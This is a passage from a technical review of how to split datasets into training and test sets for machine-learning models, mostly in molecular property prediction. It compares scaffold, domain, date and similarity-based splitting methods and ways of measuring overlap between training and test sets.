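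The same would happen with a popular set of 2,039 molecules labelled by whether they pass from the blood into the brain. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) reports that the set has 1,102 scaffolds, of which 843 occur only once. The other 259 scaffolds cover 1,196 molecules. An 80% training set holds 1,631 molecules, so it would include all 1,196 of these and 435 of the molecules with unique scaffolds. The 408 molecules left for the validation and test sets would all have unique scaffolds.

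Such a test set contains many unusual, isolated molecules and no complete series, whereas a chemist working on a new series will need predictions for dozens of its members. Sorting groups by size also gives only one split, except for how ties are ordered, so it is hard to tell how much of a score is luck. The blood-brain study instead shuffled the groups to make 200 different splits. *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (2025) uses a compromise that puts any group with more than 10% of the data in the training set. Papers that report a "scaffold split" should say which rule they used, because different rules can produce very different test sets.

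Molecules without rings cause another problem because they have no scaffold, so the software treats them all as one group, however different they are. *Empty scaffold allocation bias in molecular distribution shift evaluation* counts 320 of them among the 642 molecules of FreeSolv, a dataset of the energy released or absorbed when molecules dissolve in water. If the largest group goes to training, half of FreeSolv goes there and the test set contains only molecules with rings. The average energy, which is the label, also differs by about 0.8 standard deviations between molecules with and without rings.

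Putting the ringless group in the test set creates the opposite shift. Across many classification tasks, the median AUC was 0.72 on ordinary test sets and 0.60 on held-out molecules without rings. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

This may explain part of the effect of a scaffold split. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), replacing a random split with a scaffold split raised the error of a fingerprint model by 83% on FreeSolv, 38% on the solubility dataset ESOL and 4% on Lipophilicity. The paper suggests that lipophilicity, or how much more readily a molecule dissolves in oil than in water, depends mainly on small local groups of atoms, which many scaffolds share. But the share of ringless molecules falls in the same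 order, from 50% to 28% to 0.1%. Three datasets are too few to separate the explanations, especially as FreeSolv is also the smallest and Lipophilicity the largest.

### Do scaffold splits separate molecules well enough?

Changing one atom in a ring gives a new scaffold. Vorinostat, a cancer drug, has a benzene ring at one end. Pyroxamide differs only in having a nitrogen atom in place of one carbon in that ring, which makes the ring a pyridine. A scaffold split can therefore put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

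Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025), in *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, use this pair to show that molecules with different scaffolds can behave alike. Their potencies against the enzyme HDAC6 are within a factor of two, but against HDAC1, vorinostat is about eight times as potent as the other molecule. The training molecule's activity would therefore help predict the test molecule's, but not equally well for every target.

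*Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance* (Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester, 2024) is the best-known criticism of scaffold splits. Virtual screening means using a model to pick promising molecules from a large library. The paper uses US National Cancer Institute measurements of how strongly molecules slow the growth of 60 cancer cell lines. Guo and colleagues treated each cell line as a dataset and divided 33,118 molecules into seven parts. They tested models on each part in turn after training them on the other six.

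The 2024 paper compared splits by scaffold, by Butina clustering and by UMAP clustering. Butina clustering groups molecules with similar fingerprints, while UMAP clustering first compresses the fingerprints into a few dimensions. The 2025 paper added random splits. The average similarity between a test molecule and its nearest training molecule was 0.72 for random splits, 0.63 for scaffold splits, 0.42 for Butina splits and 0.38 for UMAP splits. Switching from random to scaffold splits therefore lowered the similarity only about a quarter as much as switching from random to UMAP splits.

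Scores followed the same pattern. The main measure was the hit rate, which the 2025 paper defines as the share of a model's 100 top-ranked molecules that are actually potent. On one breast cancer cell line, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a hit rate of 97% with the random split and 43% with the UMAP split. The hit rate of GEM, a neural network pretrained on 20 million molecules, fell from 94% to 67%. Across the 60 datasets, the random forest had the higher median hit rate on random and Butina splits, while GEM did on UMAP splits.

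The 2024 results look more dramatic partly because of how they were scored. On one cell line, the hit rates of a linear model and a random forest fell from about 80% with the scaffold split to 0% with UMAP. At that time, a molecule counted as selected if its predicted potency passed a fixed cut-off. When a model's predictions are conservative, very few molecules pass, and the hit rate depends on those few. Guo and colleagues switched to the top 100 molecules because the cut-off often selected too many or too few to test in a laboratory.

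These experiments show clearly that UMAP splits are harder than scaffold splits, but the evidence that they are more realistic is weaker. Guo and colleagues argue that the molecules in screening libraries are much more varied than those in the training data, and support this with a two-dimensional map on which 30 million library molecules cover a far larger area. But such a map distorts distances. A more direct test would be to compute how similar the library molecules are to their nearest training molecules and check whether that similarity is closer to 0.38 or to 0.63.

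Practical Cheminformatics repeated the comparison on solubility data from the company Biogen. The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. Compared with random splits, it was lower by 0.04 with scaffold splits, 0.05 with Butina and 0.11 with UMAP, though the difference for scaffold splits was within the noise. The post agrees that scaffold splits are too optimistic but prefers Butina clusters, because UMAP's compression loses some of the similarity between molecules and because its clusters vary greatly in size, which makes the scores noisier. In the cancer data, UMAP's clusters ranged from 1,801 to 7,620 molecules. Ballester's group replied in the comments that UMAP had produced better clusters than Butina on all 60 of their datasets, and that choosing a larger number of clusters can even out their sizes.

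Reimer, Do and Green (2026), in *Chemical space separation*, later compared random, scaffold and UMAP splits on eight public datasets and found less difference between them. On three of the datasets, the average similarity between training and test molecules did not differ significantly between the three kinds of split. Only 5 of 34 combinations of model and dataset had a significantly different score on scaffold splits than on random ones, and the same was true of UMAP splits. In one of the five scaffold cases, the score was higher than on random splits.

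Both results understate the differences. Reimer and colleagues made five splits of each kind and compared the scores with a rank test. With five scores against five, the smallest p-value this test can produce is about 0.008, which becomes 0.27 after their correction for 34 comparisons, so no difference could have been significant with one score per split. A random forest's AUC on BACE, a dataset of enzyme inhibitors, fell from 0.87 to 0.59 with UMAP splits, and even this counted as not significant. All the significant differences involved Chemprop, a neural network.

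Averaging similarity over all pairs of training and test molecules also hides close neighbours. If one of 1,000 training molecules has a similarity of 0.1 to a test molecule, replacing it with a near-copy at 0.9 raises that test molecule's average by only 0.0008. On the blood-brain data, the average similarity was about the same for random and UMAP splits, yet Chemprop's AUC was 0.92 on the random split and 0.77 on the UMAP split.

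Reimer and colleagues found that the more molecules a dataset had per scaffold, the less similar its training and test sets were after a scaffold split, with a rank correlation of −0.88 across the eight datasets. If every molecule had its own scaffold, a scaffold split would be a random split, so it is worth counting the molecules per scaffold before relying on a scaffold split. The blood-brain dataset, for example, has fewer than two molecules per scaffold.

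### Splitting by domain

A domain is a source or setting of data, such as a hospital, a camera or a region. A domain split holds out whole domains for testing, which suits a model that will be used in domains that contributed no training data. Anything that moves between domains can still appear in both training and test data, as did the ships that crossed the dividing line in Danish waters. Hospitals that share a scanner model or a laboratory are also not fully independent.

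The best-known collection of domain splits is WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021. Its ten datasets include wildlife photographs split by camera, tissue slides by hospital, satellite images by year and region, product reviews by reviewer, and molecules by scaffold. Koh and colleagues chose datasets with a realistic use, a shift that clearly lowered a standard model's score, and enough structure in the training data for a better method to have a chance of improving that score. They left out several natural shifts that caused no drop, such as some changes of location in driving scenes. WILDS is therefore useful for comparing methods meant to handle shift, but not for estimating how often a new domain lowers a model's score.

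The hospital dataset, Camelyon17, shows how much such choices matter. The task is to predict whether small patches of tissue contain a tumour. Standard training on three hospitals gave about 93% accuracy on other patches from those hospitals and about 70% at a fifth hospital, which the designers picked because its slides looked the most unusual. The patches used to measure the 93% came from the same slides as the training patches, so leakage may have raised that figure and accounted for some of the 23-point gap. Another hospital might also have produced a smaller drop.

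A lower score in a new domain can also mean that its examples are harder for any model. To check this, Koh and colleagues trained some models on data that included the test domain and scored them on the same test examples. If these models do well, harder examples don't explain the lower score.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared many models on the satellite and wildlife data and found that those with better scores in the familiar domains nearly always had better scores in the new ones. In such cases, a random split within the familiar domains would overstate scores for the new domains but still identify the best model. The pattern was much weaker on Camelyon17, and Teney and colleagues later found sets of models that showed the reverse. An extended version of WILDS added unlabelled data from the new domains, but most methods for using them brought little or no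 improvement over standard training.

### Splitting by date

A date split puts all data from before a cut-off date in the training set and later data in the test set. Practical Cheminformatics gives the example of training on molecules measured from January to September and testing on those from October to December. This imitates how companies use their models, which learn from past results and predict the properties of molecules not yet made. But most public benchmarks have no dates, so researchers often use scaffold splits instead.

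Robert Sheridan, a chemist at the drug company Merck, argued for date splits in 2013. He tested how well several ways of choosing a test set estimated a model's performance on molecules made after it was trained. Random splits overestimated performance, splits that held out whole classes of molecules underestimated it, and date splits came closest. Sheridan recommended using date splits alongside random splits as a standard check.

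*Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) tested the idea on private data from the drug companies Amgen and Novartis and on a public collection of protein-drug structures. On average, scaffold splits gave scores closer to those from date splits than random splits did, which supports using scaffold splits when the data has no dates. But the study also found some evidence that date splits were harder than scaffold splits, possibly because more changes over time than the molecules' scaffolds. For example, a company may take up a new target or change how it makes its measurements.

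After a date split, the test set can still contain close relatives of the training data. With a cut-off at the end of September, a series that began in August can continue into the test set. This is fair if the company will use the model on the same projects, but testing predictions about a new project requires an additional rule that keeps each series entirely in the training set or the test set. A single cut-off also tests only one period, which may have been unusually easy or hard, so it helps to repeat the test with later cut-offs.

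Splitting by date has become important for language models because their training data are often secret. LiveCodeBench, introduced by Jain and colleagues in 2024, collects programming problems from contest websites along with their release dates, so a model can be scored only on problems published after its training data ended. Jain and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Instruct-33B's score dropped sharply on problems LeetCode had published after August 2023, shortly before the model's release. The drop was much smaller on the other sites. This points to leakage from LeetCode, since a general weakness on newer problems should have lowered the model's scores on every site.

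A publication date rules out exact copies only if the problem was new on that date. Contest authors reuse old ideas, and a date check would miss the differently worded duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in training data if those were older than the test problems. Once developers train a new model on more recent data, that data may include last year's test problems, so the benchmark needs a steady supply of new ones. Scores from different periods are then hard to compare, because the newer problems may be easier or harder.

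## Splitting by similarity: clusters, thresholds and optimisation

Similarity-based splits compare records using a similarity function and usually a threshold above which two records count as close. Clustering keeps most close records together, and threshold graphs keep all of them together. Optimisation methods look for the split that deletes the fewest records or leaves the least similarity between the sets.

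Five molecules are enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose they have these Tanimoto similarities:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B | | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | | | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| D | | | | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the close pairs are A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E. A and B belong to one chemical series, D and E to another, and C lies between the two series.

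### Clusters without a guaranteed gap

Butina clustering, published in 1999, is a classic method for molecules:

1. Count how many close neighbours each molecule has.
2. Make the molecule with the most neighbours the centre of a cluster, and put all its neighbours in that cluster.
3. Set the cluster aside and repeat with the remaining molecules.

The designer then assigns whole clusters to the training, validation and test sets. In the example, B, C and D have two neighbours each, so the result depends on which one the program picks first. If it picks B, the clusters are {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and the close pair C–D can end up in different sets. If it picks C, the clusters are {B, C, D}, {A} and {E}, and the split can separate A from B, the most similar pair.

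Every molecule in a Butina cluster is close to the cluster's centre, but molecules in different clusters can also be close to each other (Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues, 2025, *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain*). The method enforces a minimum distance only between cluster centres, although a review, *De Novo Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra* (Schneider, Kholmanskikh and colleagues, 2026), describes it as enforcing one between clusters.

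UMAP splits add a step before clustering. *KinDEL* (2024), a dataset of possible inhibitors of enzymes called kinases, uses UMAP to compress each molecule's 1,024-bit fingerprint into ten numbers, so that molecules with similar fingerprints tend to lie near each other. It then clusters these points and repeatedly assigns the largest remaining cluster to whichever set is currently smallest. A scaffold split would have been too easy because many of the dataset's roughly 300,000 scaffolds belong to a single molecule, and the most common one is a plain benzene ring.

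*Calibration and generalizability of probabilistic models on low-data chemical datasets with DIONYSUS* (2022) also uses UMAP, but first adds the label to each molecule's description so that no cluster has an extreme imbalance of labels. None of this guarantees a gap between clusters, so two neighbours near a boundary can still fall on different sides. UMAP's compression can also move similar molecules apart.

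### Keeping every close pair together

Splitting with a threshold graph guarantees a minimum gap between the training and test sets. Each record is a node, and an edge joins every pair whose similarity is above the threshold. A connected component contains all the records that can be reached from one another by following edges. Placing each component entirely in one set keeps every close pair together. This is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, in which one close pair is enough to merge two clusters.

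Without molecule C, the example has two components, {A, B} and {D, E}. If one goes in the training set and the other in the test set, no similarity between the sets exceeds 0.30. Adding C creates the edges B–C and C–D, which join all five molecules into one component. A and E must now stay together although their similarity is only 0.15, and no split is possible.

Fernández-Díaz and colleagues' method, CCPart, fills the test set with the smallest components first until it reaches the requested size. They wanted to test models at a series of thresholds, so they needed a strict gap at each threshold and no deleted records, because deleting different amounts of data at different thresholds would have distorted the comparison. Like sending the rarest scaffolds to the test set, taking the smallest components first favours isolated, unusual examples. It also produces only one split per threshold.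 At low thresholds there may be no usable split, since the small components together may not contain enough records.

MassSpecGym's own split also uses single linkage, but with a distance instead of a similarity. The distance is based on the maximum common edge subgraph (MCES), the largest set of bonds that two molecules have in common. If $W$ is the total weight of a molecule's bonds, with 1 for a single bond, 1.5 for an aromatic bond, 2 for a double bond and 3 for a triple bond, then

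$$d(A,B)=W(A)+W(B)-2\,W(\text{common part})$$

Benzene and cyclohexane both have a ring of six carbons, but benzene's ring bonds are aromatic and cyclohexane's are single. Benzene has a weight of 9, cyclohexane has a weight of 6, and their common part has a weight of 6, so the distance between them is 3.

In *MassSpecGym*, Bushuiev, Bushuiev and colleagues (2024) put any two molecules less than 10 apart in the same cluster. They preferred this distance to Tanimoto similarity because it is easier to interpret and better reflects how chemical reactions modify molecules. One cluster contained 65% of the molecules, which left more than they needed for validation and testing. They therefore moved some of the smaller clusters to the training set, which gave final shares of 79% for training, 11% for validation and 10% for testing. They also balanced the sets by instrument type and other measurement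 conditions.

### Deleting the records in between

When one component contains nearly everything, a designer can break it up by deleting a few records. *Lo-Hi* (Steshin, 2023) does this in a split that imitates the search for a first active molecule that is new enough to patent. No test molecule may have a Tanimoto similarity above 0.4 to any training molecule, and at this threshold 95% of the molecules in a typical dataset form one component. The threshold comes from a study in which 143 experts from drug regulators judged 100 pairs of molecules. At a similarity of about 0.4, half of the experts considered the pair dissimilar.

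Lo-Hi looks for the smallest number of deletions that leaves sets of the requested sizes with no close pair between them. In the example, the only way to get two sets of two molecules is to delete C. For larger datasets, Lo-Hi uses integer programming, a general method for finding the best combination of whole-number choices. The variable $y_v^i$ is 1 if molecule $v$ goes to set $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is the minimum size of set $i$. The program maximises the number of molecules kept:

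$$\max \sum_{i}\sum_{v} y_v^i$$

subject to three rules:

- Each molecule goes to at most one set: $\sum_i y_v^i \le 1$. If all its variables are 0, it is deleted.
- Close molecules $u$ and $v$ cannot go to different sets: $y_u^i+y_v^j\le 1$ whenever $i\ne j$.
- Each set is large enough: $\sum_v y_v^i\ge b_i$.

This was too slow for a dataset of 6,000 molecules, so Steshin first grouped the molecules by Butina clustering and let the program keep or delete whole clusters. For a 90:10 split, Lo-Hi deleted 1.5% of that dataset and 3.8% of a set of about 40,000 molecules tested against HIV. A simpler method, which makes a scaffold split and then deletes test molecules too similar to the training set, removed 17.0% of the first dataset and 14.2% of the second.

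GraphPart, a tool for proteins, also discards some records. It restricts which clusters can merge, so that no part grows too large, and removes records that are still too similar to those in another part.

Refnd, released in 2026, avoids comparing every pair of records. It has three steps:

1. Build an approximate threshold graph. Refnd links each record to some of its neighbours and finds other neighbours by following these links. The number of comparisons grows roughly as $n\log n$ instead of $n^2$.
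2. Divide large components into communities, which have many edges inside them and few to the rest of the graph. Whole communities go to the training or test set.
3. Delete every training record that still has an edge to a test record.

In the example, Refnd could put {A, B, C} in training and {D, E} in the test set, then delete C.

*Refnd* tests the method on 11,059 peptides, predicting how well each one stops the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*. It compares a random split, a split by MMseqs2 (a fast clustering program for proteins) and its own split, the last two with a threshold of 50% sequence identity. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured potency, averaged over ten splits:

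| Model | Random | MMseqs2 | Refnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.516 |
| Neural network | 0.664 | 0.575 | 0.505 |

MMseqs2 uses heuristics that miss some similar pairs, and many test peptides in its split still had a training neighbour above 50% identity. Refnd left only a few such peptides, which remained because its graph is approximate. The neural network's lead over the linear model disappeared with Refnd, which suggests that much of the lead came from recognising peptides similar to those in the training set. Training set size doesn't explain the lower scores with Refnd, because the training sets in the other two splits were cut to the same size.

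A check on one random split supports this explanation. On the 1,494 test peptides with a training neighbour of at least 80% identity, the neural network's correlation was 0.729. On the 231 with no training neighbour above 50%, it was 0.498, close to its score with Refnd. The 0.498 has a standard error of about 0.05 because it comes from so few peptides.

The training, validation and test sets together averaged 8,869 peptides, so about 20% of the data was lost, although the paper describes the number of deleted records as small. Some of this loss comes from applying the procedure twice, once to separate the test set and again to separate the validation set.

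### Minimising the total similarity

DataSAIL, by Joeres and colleagues, keeps all records and accepts that some close pairs will be separated. Among the splits that meet its constraints, it looks for the one with the lowest leakage score L(π), the total similarity between records in different sets. There are two constraints:

- **Size.** Each set must contain at least its requested share of the records, minus a tolerance. With 1,000 records, a 10% test set and a tolerance of 5%, the test set needs at least 95 records.
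- **Classes.** Each set must also contain its share of every class, with a separate tolerance. If 100 of the records are toxic and the tolerance is 10%, at least 9 toxic records must go to the test set.

The best 3:2 split of the five molecules is {A, B, C} and {D, E}, with a total similarity of 1.87 between the sets. The next best, {A, B} and {C, D, E}, has a total of 1.95. DataSAIL keeps C, but C and D are in different sets despite a similarity of 0.62.

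Finding the best 3:2 split of five molecules is easy because there are only ten to compare, but 100 molecules can be divided into two halves in about $5\times10^{28}$ ways. Joeres and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of records. Their proof uses the problem of dividing a graph into equal parts while cutting as few edges as possible, which is known to be NP-hard. If records joined by an edge have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0, minimising the total similarity between equal sets is the same problem.

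DataSAIL therefore uses an approximation:

1. Compute the similarities between all records.
2. Group the records into a fixed number of clusters.
3. Compute the similarities between clusters, and use integer programming to assign the clusters to sets. Larger clusters count for more.
4. Put each record in the same set as its cluster.

The number of clusters does not depend on the size of the dataset, so the third step stays manageable. On Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests, about 50 clusters gave good splits, and using more than 150 did not improve them further. The work in the first step still grows with the square of the number of records. DataSAIL was the slowest tool in the paper's comparison, but it finished on every dataset, while Lo-Hi produced no result within 12 hours on MUV, a set of about 93,000 molecules.

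DataSAIL had a lower leakage score than all the other methods tested, including Lo-Hi, on Tox21 and on QM8, a dataset of molecules' electronic properties. This comparison favours DataSAIL because it minimises that score, whereas Lo-Hi limits the similarity of the closest pair of training and test molecules. The leakage score is a total, so it can be low even when a few test molecules are near-copies of training molecules.

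### Splitting pairs on one side or both

DataSAIL also splits datasets of pairs, such as a drug and a protein. In a one-sided split, it clusters only the drugs or only the proteins, and each pair goes into the same set as that drug or protein.

In a two-sided split, DataSAIL clusters the drugs and the proteins separately and assigns both kinds of cluster to sets. Like any split by both drug and protein, this loses the pairs whose drug and protein land in different sets. Adding a validation set makes the test set even smaller. If every drug has been measured against every protein, an 80:10:10 split of both leaves only 1% of the pairs for validation and 1% for testing. Joeres and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for lost pairs to the objective, but DataSAIL does not yet have one.

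Both types of split also have a simpler version that keeps the records of each drug or protein together but ignores similarities between different ones. Comparing a model's results on the two versions shows how much it relies on similar drugs or proteins in the training data, as opposed to identical ones. Of the seven splitting tools that Joeres and colleagues compared, only DataSAIL could make two-sided splits without extra work by the user.

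### Choosing between the methods

Keeping a strict gap without dropping any records requires keeping every component whole, so the sizes of the components determine which splits are possible. When one component contains most of the data, the designer has to give up the gap, some of the records or the requested split sizes.

| Method | Guaranteed gap | Keeps all records | Requested sizes | Scale |
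|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butina | No | Yes | Approximate, if clusters are small | Compares all pairs |
| UMAP and clustering | No | Yes | Approximate, depending on the clusters | At least 300,000 molecules in KinDEL |
| CCPart | Yes | Yes | Only if no component is too large | 400,000 proteins within a day |
| GraphPart | Yes | No | Approximate | Compares all pairs |
| Lo-Hi | Yes | No, lost 1.5% and 3.8% | Yes | About 40,000 molecules |
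| DataSAIL, one-sided | No | Yes | Within a chosen tolerance | Compares all pairs |
| Refnd | Almost | No, lost about 20% | Approximate | Avoids comparing all pairs; tested on 11,059 peptides |

The percentages of data lost come from different datasets and thresholds, so they don't show that Refnd is more wasteful than Lo-Hi. CCPart is the simplest choice when the components are small. If they aren't, Lo-Hi or Refnd is suitable for testing a claim about examples unlike anything in the training set, because a few near-copies could undermine the result. DataSAIL makes more sense when each measurement is expensive or when rare classes must appear in every set.

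### The same rule on a larger library

As a dataset grows, its components can merge but never separate. *Critical Mass* (Oga, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects the MassSpecGym rule, which Bushuiev and colleagues had applied to about 29,000 molecules. *Critical Mass* uses a set of 227,690 molecules, combined from two newer public libraries, SpectraVerse and Enveda-180.

Computing the split was difficult because the library has 26 billion pairs, and finding the exact distance for one pair can require solving a separate integer program. Oga and colleagues ruled out most pairs with simple lower bounds. For instance, two molecules whose total bond weights differ by 10 or more must be at least 10 apart. They also skipped pairs of molecules already in the same component, because their distance no longer mattered. Only 11.5 million pairs, or 0.04%, needed an integer program, and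 the calculation took about 16 hours on one large machine. Once the integer programs had enough time to finish, the method exactly reproduced the published clusters on MassSpecGym's own data.

The largest component contained 95.5% of the new library. It has to stay whole, so at most 4.5% of the molecules can be in the test set if the large component is used for training. Random samples of the library show how this share falls:

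| Molecules in the library | In the largest component | Outside it | Number outside it, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63.5% | 36.5% | 3,700 |
| 20,000 | 77.1% | 22.9% | 4,600 |
| 40,000 | 86.2% | 13.8% | 5,500 |
| 80,000 | 91.4% | 8.6% | 6,900 |
| 160,000 | 94.5% | 5.5% | 8,800 |
| 227,690 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 10,250 |

Each new molecule can act as a bridge, like C in the example. In MassSpecGym's data, a molecule has on average 98 others within a distance of 10. Doubling a library without changing its mix of molecules roughly doubles this average, so fewer molecules remain unconnected.

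The shrinking share of molecules outside the largest component makes a standard 80:10:10 split impossible, but the number available for testing rises. There are 10,250 of them, more than three times the 3,170 in MassSpecGym's test set. The more serious problem is that they are unlike the rest of the library. A random molecule outside the largest component is heavier than a random one inside it 88.1% of the time, compared with about 70% in the samples of 10,000.

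### Why the test molecules are heavier

With a distance threshold of 10, large molecules must share a greater proportion of their structure than small ones to count as close. Two small molecules, each with a total bond weight of 14, have a distance of $28-2c$, where $c$ is the weight of their common part. They count as close if $c$ is more than 9, or 64% of each molecule. Two large molecules, each with a weight of 83, count as close only if $c$ is more than 78, or 94%.

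Small molecules therefore tend to have close neighbours and join the large component, while large ones are more likely to stay outside it, even when most of their structure matches a training molecule. As the library grows, small molecules join faster than large ones, so the molecules left for testing become increasingly heavy. Larger molecules also break apart in more complicated ways, which makes their spectra harder to interpret. A low score on such a test set may mean that a model performs poorly on new structures, large molecules or both.

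The mix of molecules in the library could also have caused the difference in mass, so Oga and colleagues repeated the analysis on Enveda-180 alone, where masses vary much less. Only 0.84% of its molecules were outside the largest component, and they were still heavier than those inside it 83.6% of the time. In a third library, which combined SpectraVerse with natural products from the COCONUT database, the components merged more slowly. At 160,000 molecules, 14.6% were outside the largest one, against 5.5% in the main library. How fast the components merge therefore depends on how varied the library is, but the direction was the same in all three.

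The study has several limits. Both spectral libraries have uneven mass distributions, and Enveda-180 supplies about 80% of the combined one. Only 19.4% of the molecules in the COCONUT library have measured spectra, so it could not serve as a real benchmark. When a distance calculation ran out of time, Oga and colleagues counted the pair as close to avoid leakage. This made little difference, because finishing the calculations that could have changed the result lowered the largest component's share only from 95.50% to 95.34%. More importantly, they trained no models, so we don't know how much the heavier test molecules would change scores. Their warning applies to anyone who uses the same rule on a larger library, not to the existing MassSpecGym benchmark, which keeps its original molecules and split.

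### What could replace the rule

Oga and colleagues call for a criterion that keeps its meaning as libraries grow, but they don't propose one. They did test a lower distance threshold of 5, at which the largest component contains 26.5% of the library, so an 80:10:10 split is possible. The median mass is then 331 daltons in the training data and 343 in the held-out data, a difference of 12 daltons, compared with 122 at a threshold of 10.

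The lower threshold also allows more similar molecules on opposite sides of the split. The median Tanimoto similarity between a held-out molecule and its nearest training molecule rises from 0.43 to 0.57, compared with 0.65 for a random split. The share of held-out molecules with a training neighbour above 0.7 rises from 4.1% to 8.7%, still far below the 34.9% for a random split. The lower threshold is a reasonable compromise for now, but its components would also merge as the library grew.

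A relative threshold would address the difference in mass more directly. For example, two molecules could count as close if they share more than 80% of their bond weight, whatever their size. This would not stop components from merging, since Tanimoto similarity is already relative and Steshin still found 95% of molecules in one component. It would therefore need to be combined with a method that deletes the molecules in between, such as Lo-Hi or Refnd.

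For an established benchmark, it is probably best to keep the test set fixed and filter new training data against it. Liu and colleagues do this for the pretraining data in their updated version of MassSpecGym, providing sets of 2.5 million and 50 million molecules that respect their similarity limit of 0.7. A new molecule may be excluded from training, but it can't change the test set or merge parts of it with the training data. The test set would gradually become less representative of newly measured molecules, so it would need occasional replacement.

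Each of these rules guarantees a gap only under the similarity function it uses. Tetradecanoic acid has a chain of 14 carbon atoms and pentacosanoic acid has one of 25. Their MCES distance is 11, so the MassSpecGym rule can put one in training and the other in test. But their fingerprints are identical, because a fingerprint records which small pieces a molecule contains, not how often they occur. Many models first predict a fingerprint from the spectrum, and such a model would already have been trained on the test molecule's exact fingerprint. Oga and colleagues found 26 held-out molecules with the same fingerprint as a training molecule at a threshold of 10, and 70 at a threshold of 5. Checking the finished split with a second similarity function would catch such cases.

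## Measuring how much the test set overlaps with the training set

A designer can measure the overlap in any finished split, however it was made. The measurement usually starts with $s(x)$, the similarity between each test example $x$ and the training example most similar to it. Some measures summarise these values in one number, while others add up the similarity to all training examples or take the labels into account.

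### The distribution of nearest-training similarity

The most informative option is to plot $s(x)$ for the whole test set, because very different test sets can have the same average. The average is 0.55 if half of the test examples have an exact copy in the training set and the other half have a nearest neighbour with a similarity of 0.1, but also if every test example has a nearest neighbour with a similarity of 0.55. A model could get half of the answers right in the first case by copying labels, whereas the second test set has no exact copies in the training set.

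The plot needs a reference because $s(x)$ tends to rise as the training set grows, since each new training example is another chance of a close match. A random split of the same data into sets of the same sizes is a convenient reference. Money-Kyrle, Dablander and colleagues (2026) use it to check their splits in *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints*. They pretrain graph neural networks, which process a molecule as a network of atoms and bonds, to predict fingerprints, and then test them on 40 tasks.

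For each dataset, they formed Butina clusters in which a Tanimoto similarity of 0.35 to the cluster's centre was enough for membership. They divided the clusters into five parts and used each part once as the test set. Repeating this 200 times gave 1,000 splits per dataset. They then compared these with random splits:

1. Compute $s(x)$ for a molecule every time it appears in a test set.
2. Average these values, which gives one number per molecule.
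3. Do the same for random splits.
4. Calculate the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between the two sets of averages.

For two lists of $n$ numbers, $W_1$ is easy to compute. Sort both lists, and average the differences between the numbers in the same position:

$$W_1=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a_{(i)}-b_{(i)}\right|$$

If three molecules have average similarities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 with Butina splits and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with random splits, then $W_1=(0.2+0.3+0.4)/3=0.3$. $W_1$ is in units of similarity, so it directly measures how far the Butina splits moved the test molecules from their neighbours.

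Money-Kyrle and colleagues used a sign-flip permutation test to check whether the difference between the two kinds of split could be due to chance. If the kind of split made no difference, it would not matter which of a molecule's two averages came from which kind. The test therefore swaps the two averages for a random selection of molecules and recalculates the difference, repeating this 9,999 times with a new selection each time. The p-value is the share of results at least as large as the real one, counting the real one itself, so it can't be lower than 1 in 10,000. They counted p-values below 0.05 as significant.

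Statistical significance is a low bar for a dataset such as Lipophilicity, with 4,200 molecules, because even a tiny difference would be significant. Related molecules are also not independent, which makes the p-values too small. The distance itself is therefore more useful than its significance. Averaging a molecule's highest similarity to the training set over many splits can also give a value that occurs in none of them. In a random five-part split, a molecule's closest relative is in the training set about 80% of the time. If that relative has a similarity of 0.9 and the next closest has 0.4, the molecule's average is 0.8.

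### The mean and the share above a threshold

The simplest summary is the mean over the $m$ test examples:

$$\bar{s}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in\text{test}}s(x)$$

Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, proposed this measure for text. They count the words in each text, ignoring very common ones, and take the cosine similarity between the counts, on a scale from 0 to 100. They repeat the calculation with runs of two and three words.

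One of their datasets, AIMed, asks whether a sentence describes an interaction between two marked proteins. A sentence that mentions several proteins produces several examples, which differ only in which proteins are marked. With a random split, the mean similarity was 97 for single words and 73 for three-word sequences. Keeping all examples from one document together lowered these figures to 67 and 21, and the F1 scores of three models, which combine precision and recall, fell by 13 to 14 points. Single-word similarity fell less, probably because unrelated biomedical texts share much of their vocabulary.

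Another summary is cross-split overlap, the share of test examples with at least one training neighbour at or above a threshold $\tau$:

$$O_\tau=\frac{1}{m}\,\bigl|\{x\in\text{test}: s(x)\ge\tau\}\bigr|$$

The SPECTRA evaluation framework also relies on this share. The share is easy to interpret if the threshold has a clear meaning, such as the similarity below which chemists no longer consider two molecules alike, but it can change greatly with the threshold. Elangovan and colleagues divided four test sets into bands by similarity to the training set and scored the language model BERT on each band. The table shows the results for three of the test sets. ChEMU contains chemical names in patents, BC2GM gene names in biomedical sentences, and SST-2 opinions from film reviews. The scores are F1 for ChEMU and BC2GM and accuracy for SST-2.

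| Nearest-training similarity | ChEMU: share | Score | BC2GM: share | Score | SST-2: share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 0% | – | 19.8% | 74.5 | 1.1% | 85.0 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 10% | 85.6 | 74.1% | 82.4 | 66.8% | 93.4 |
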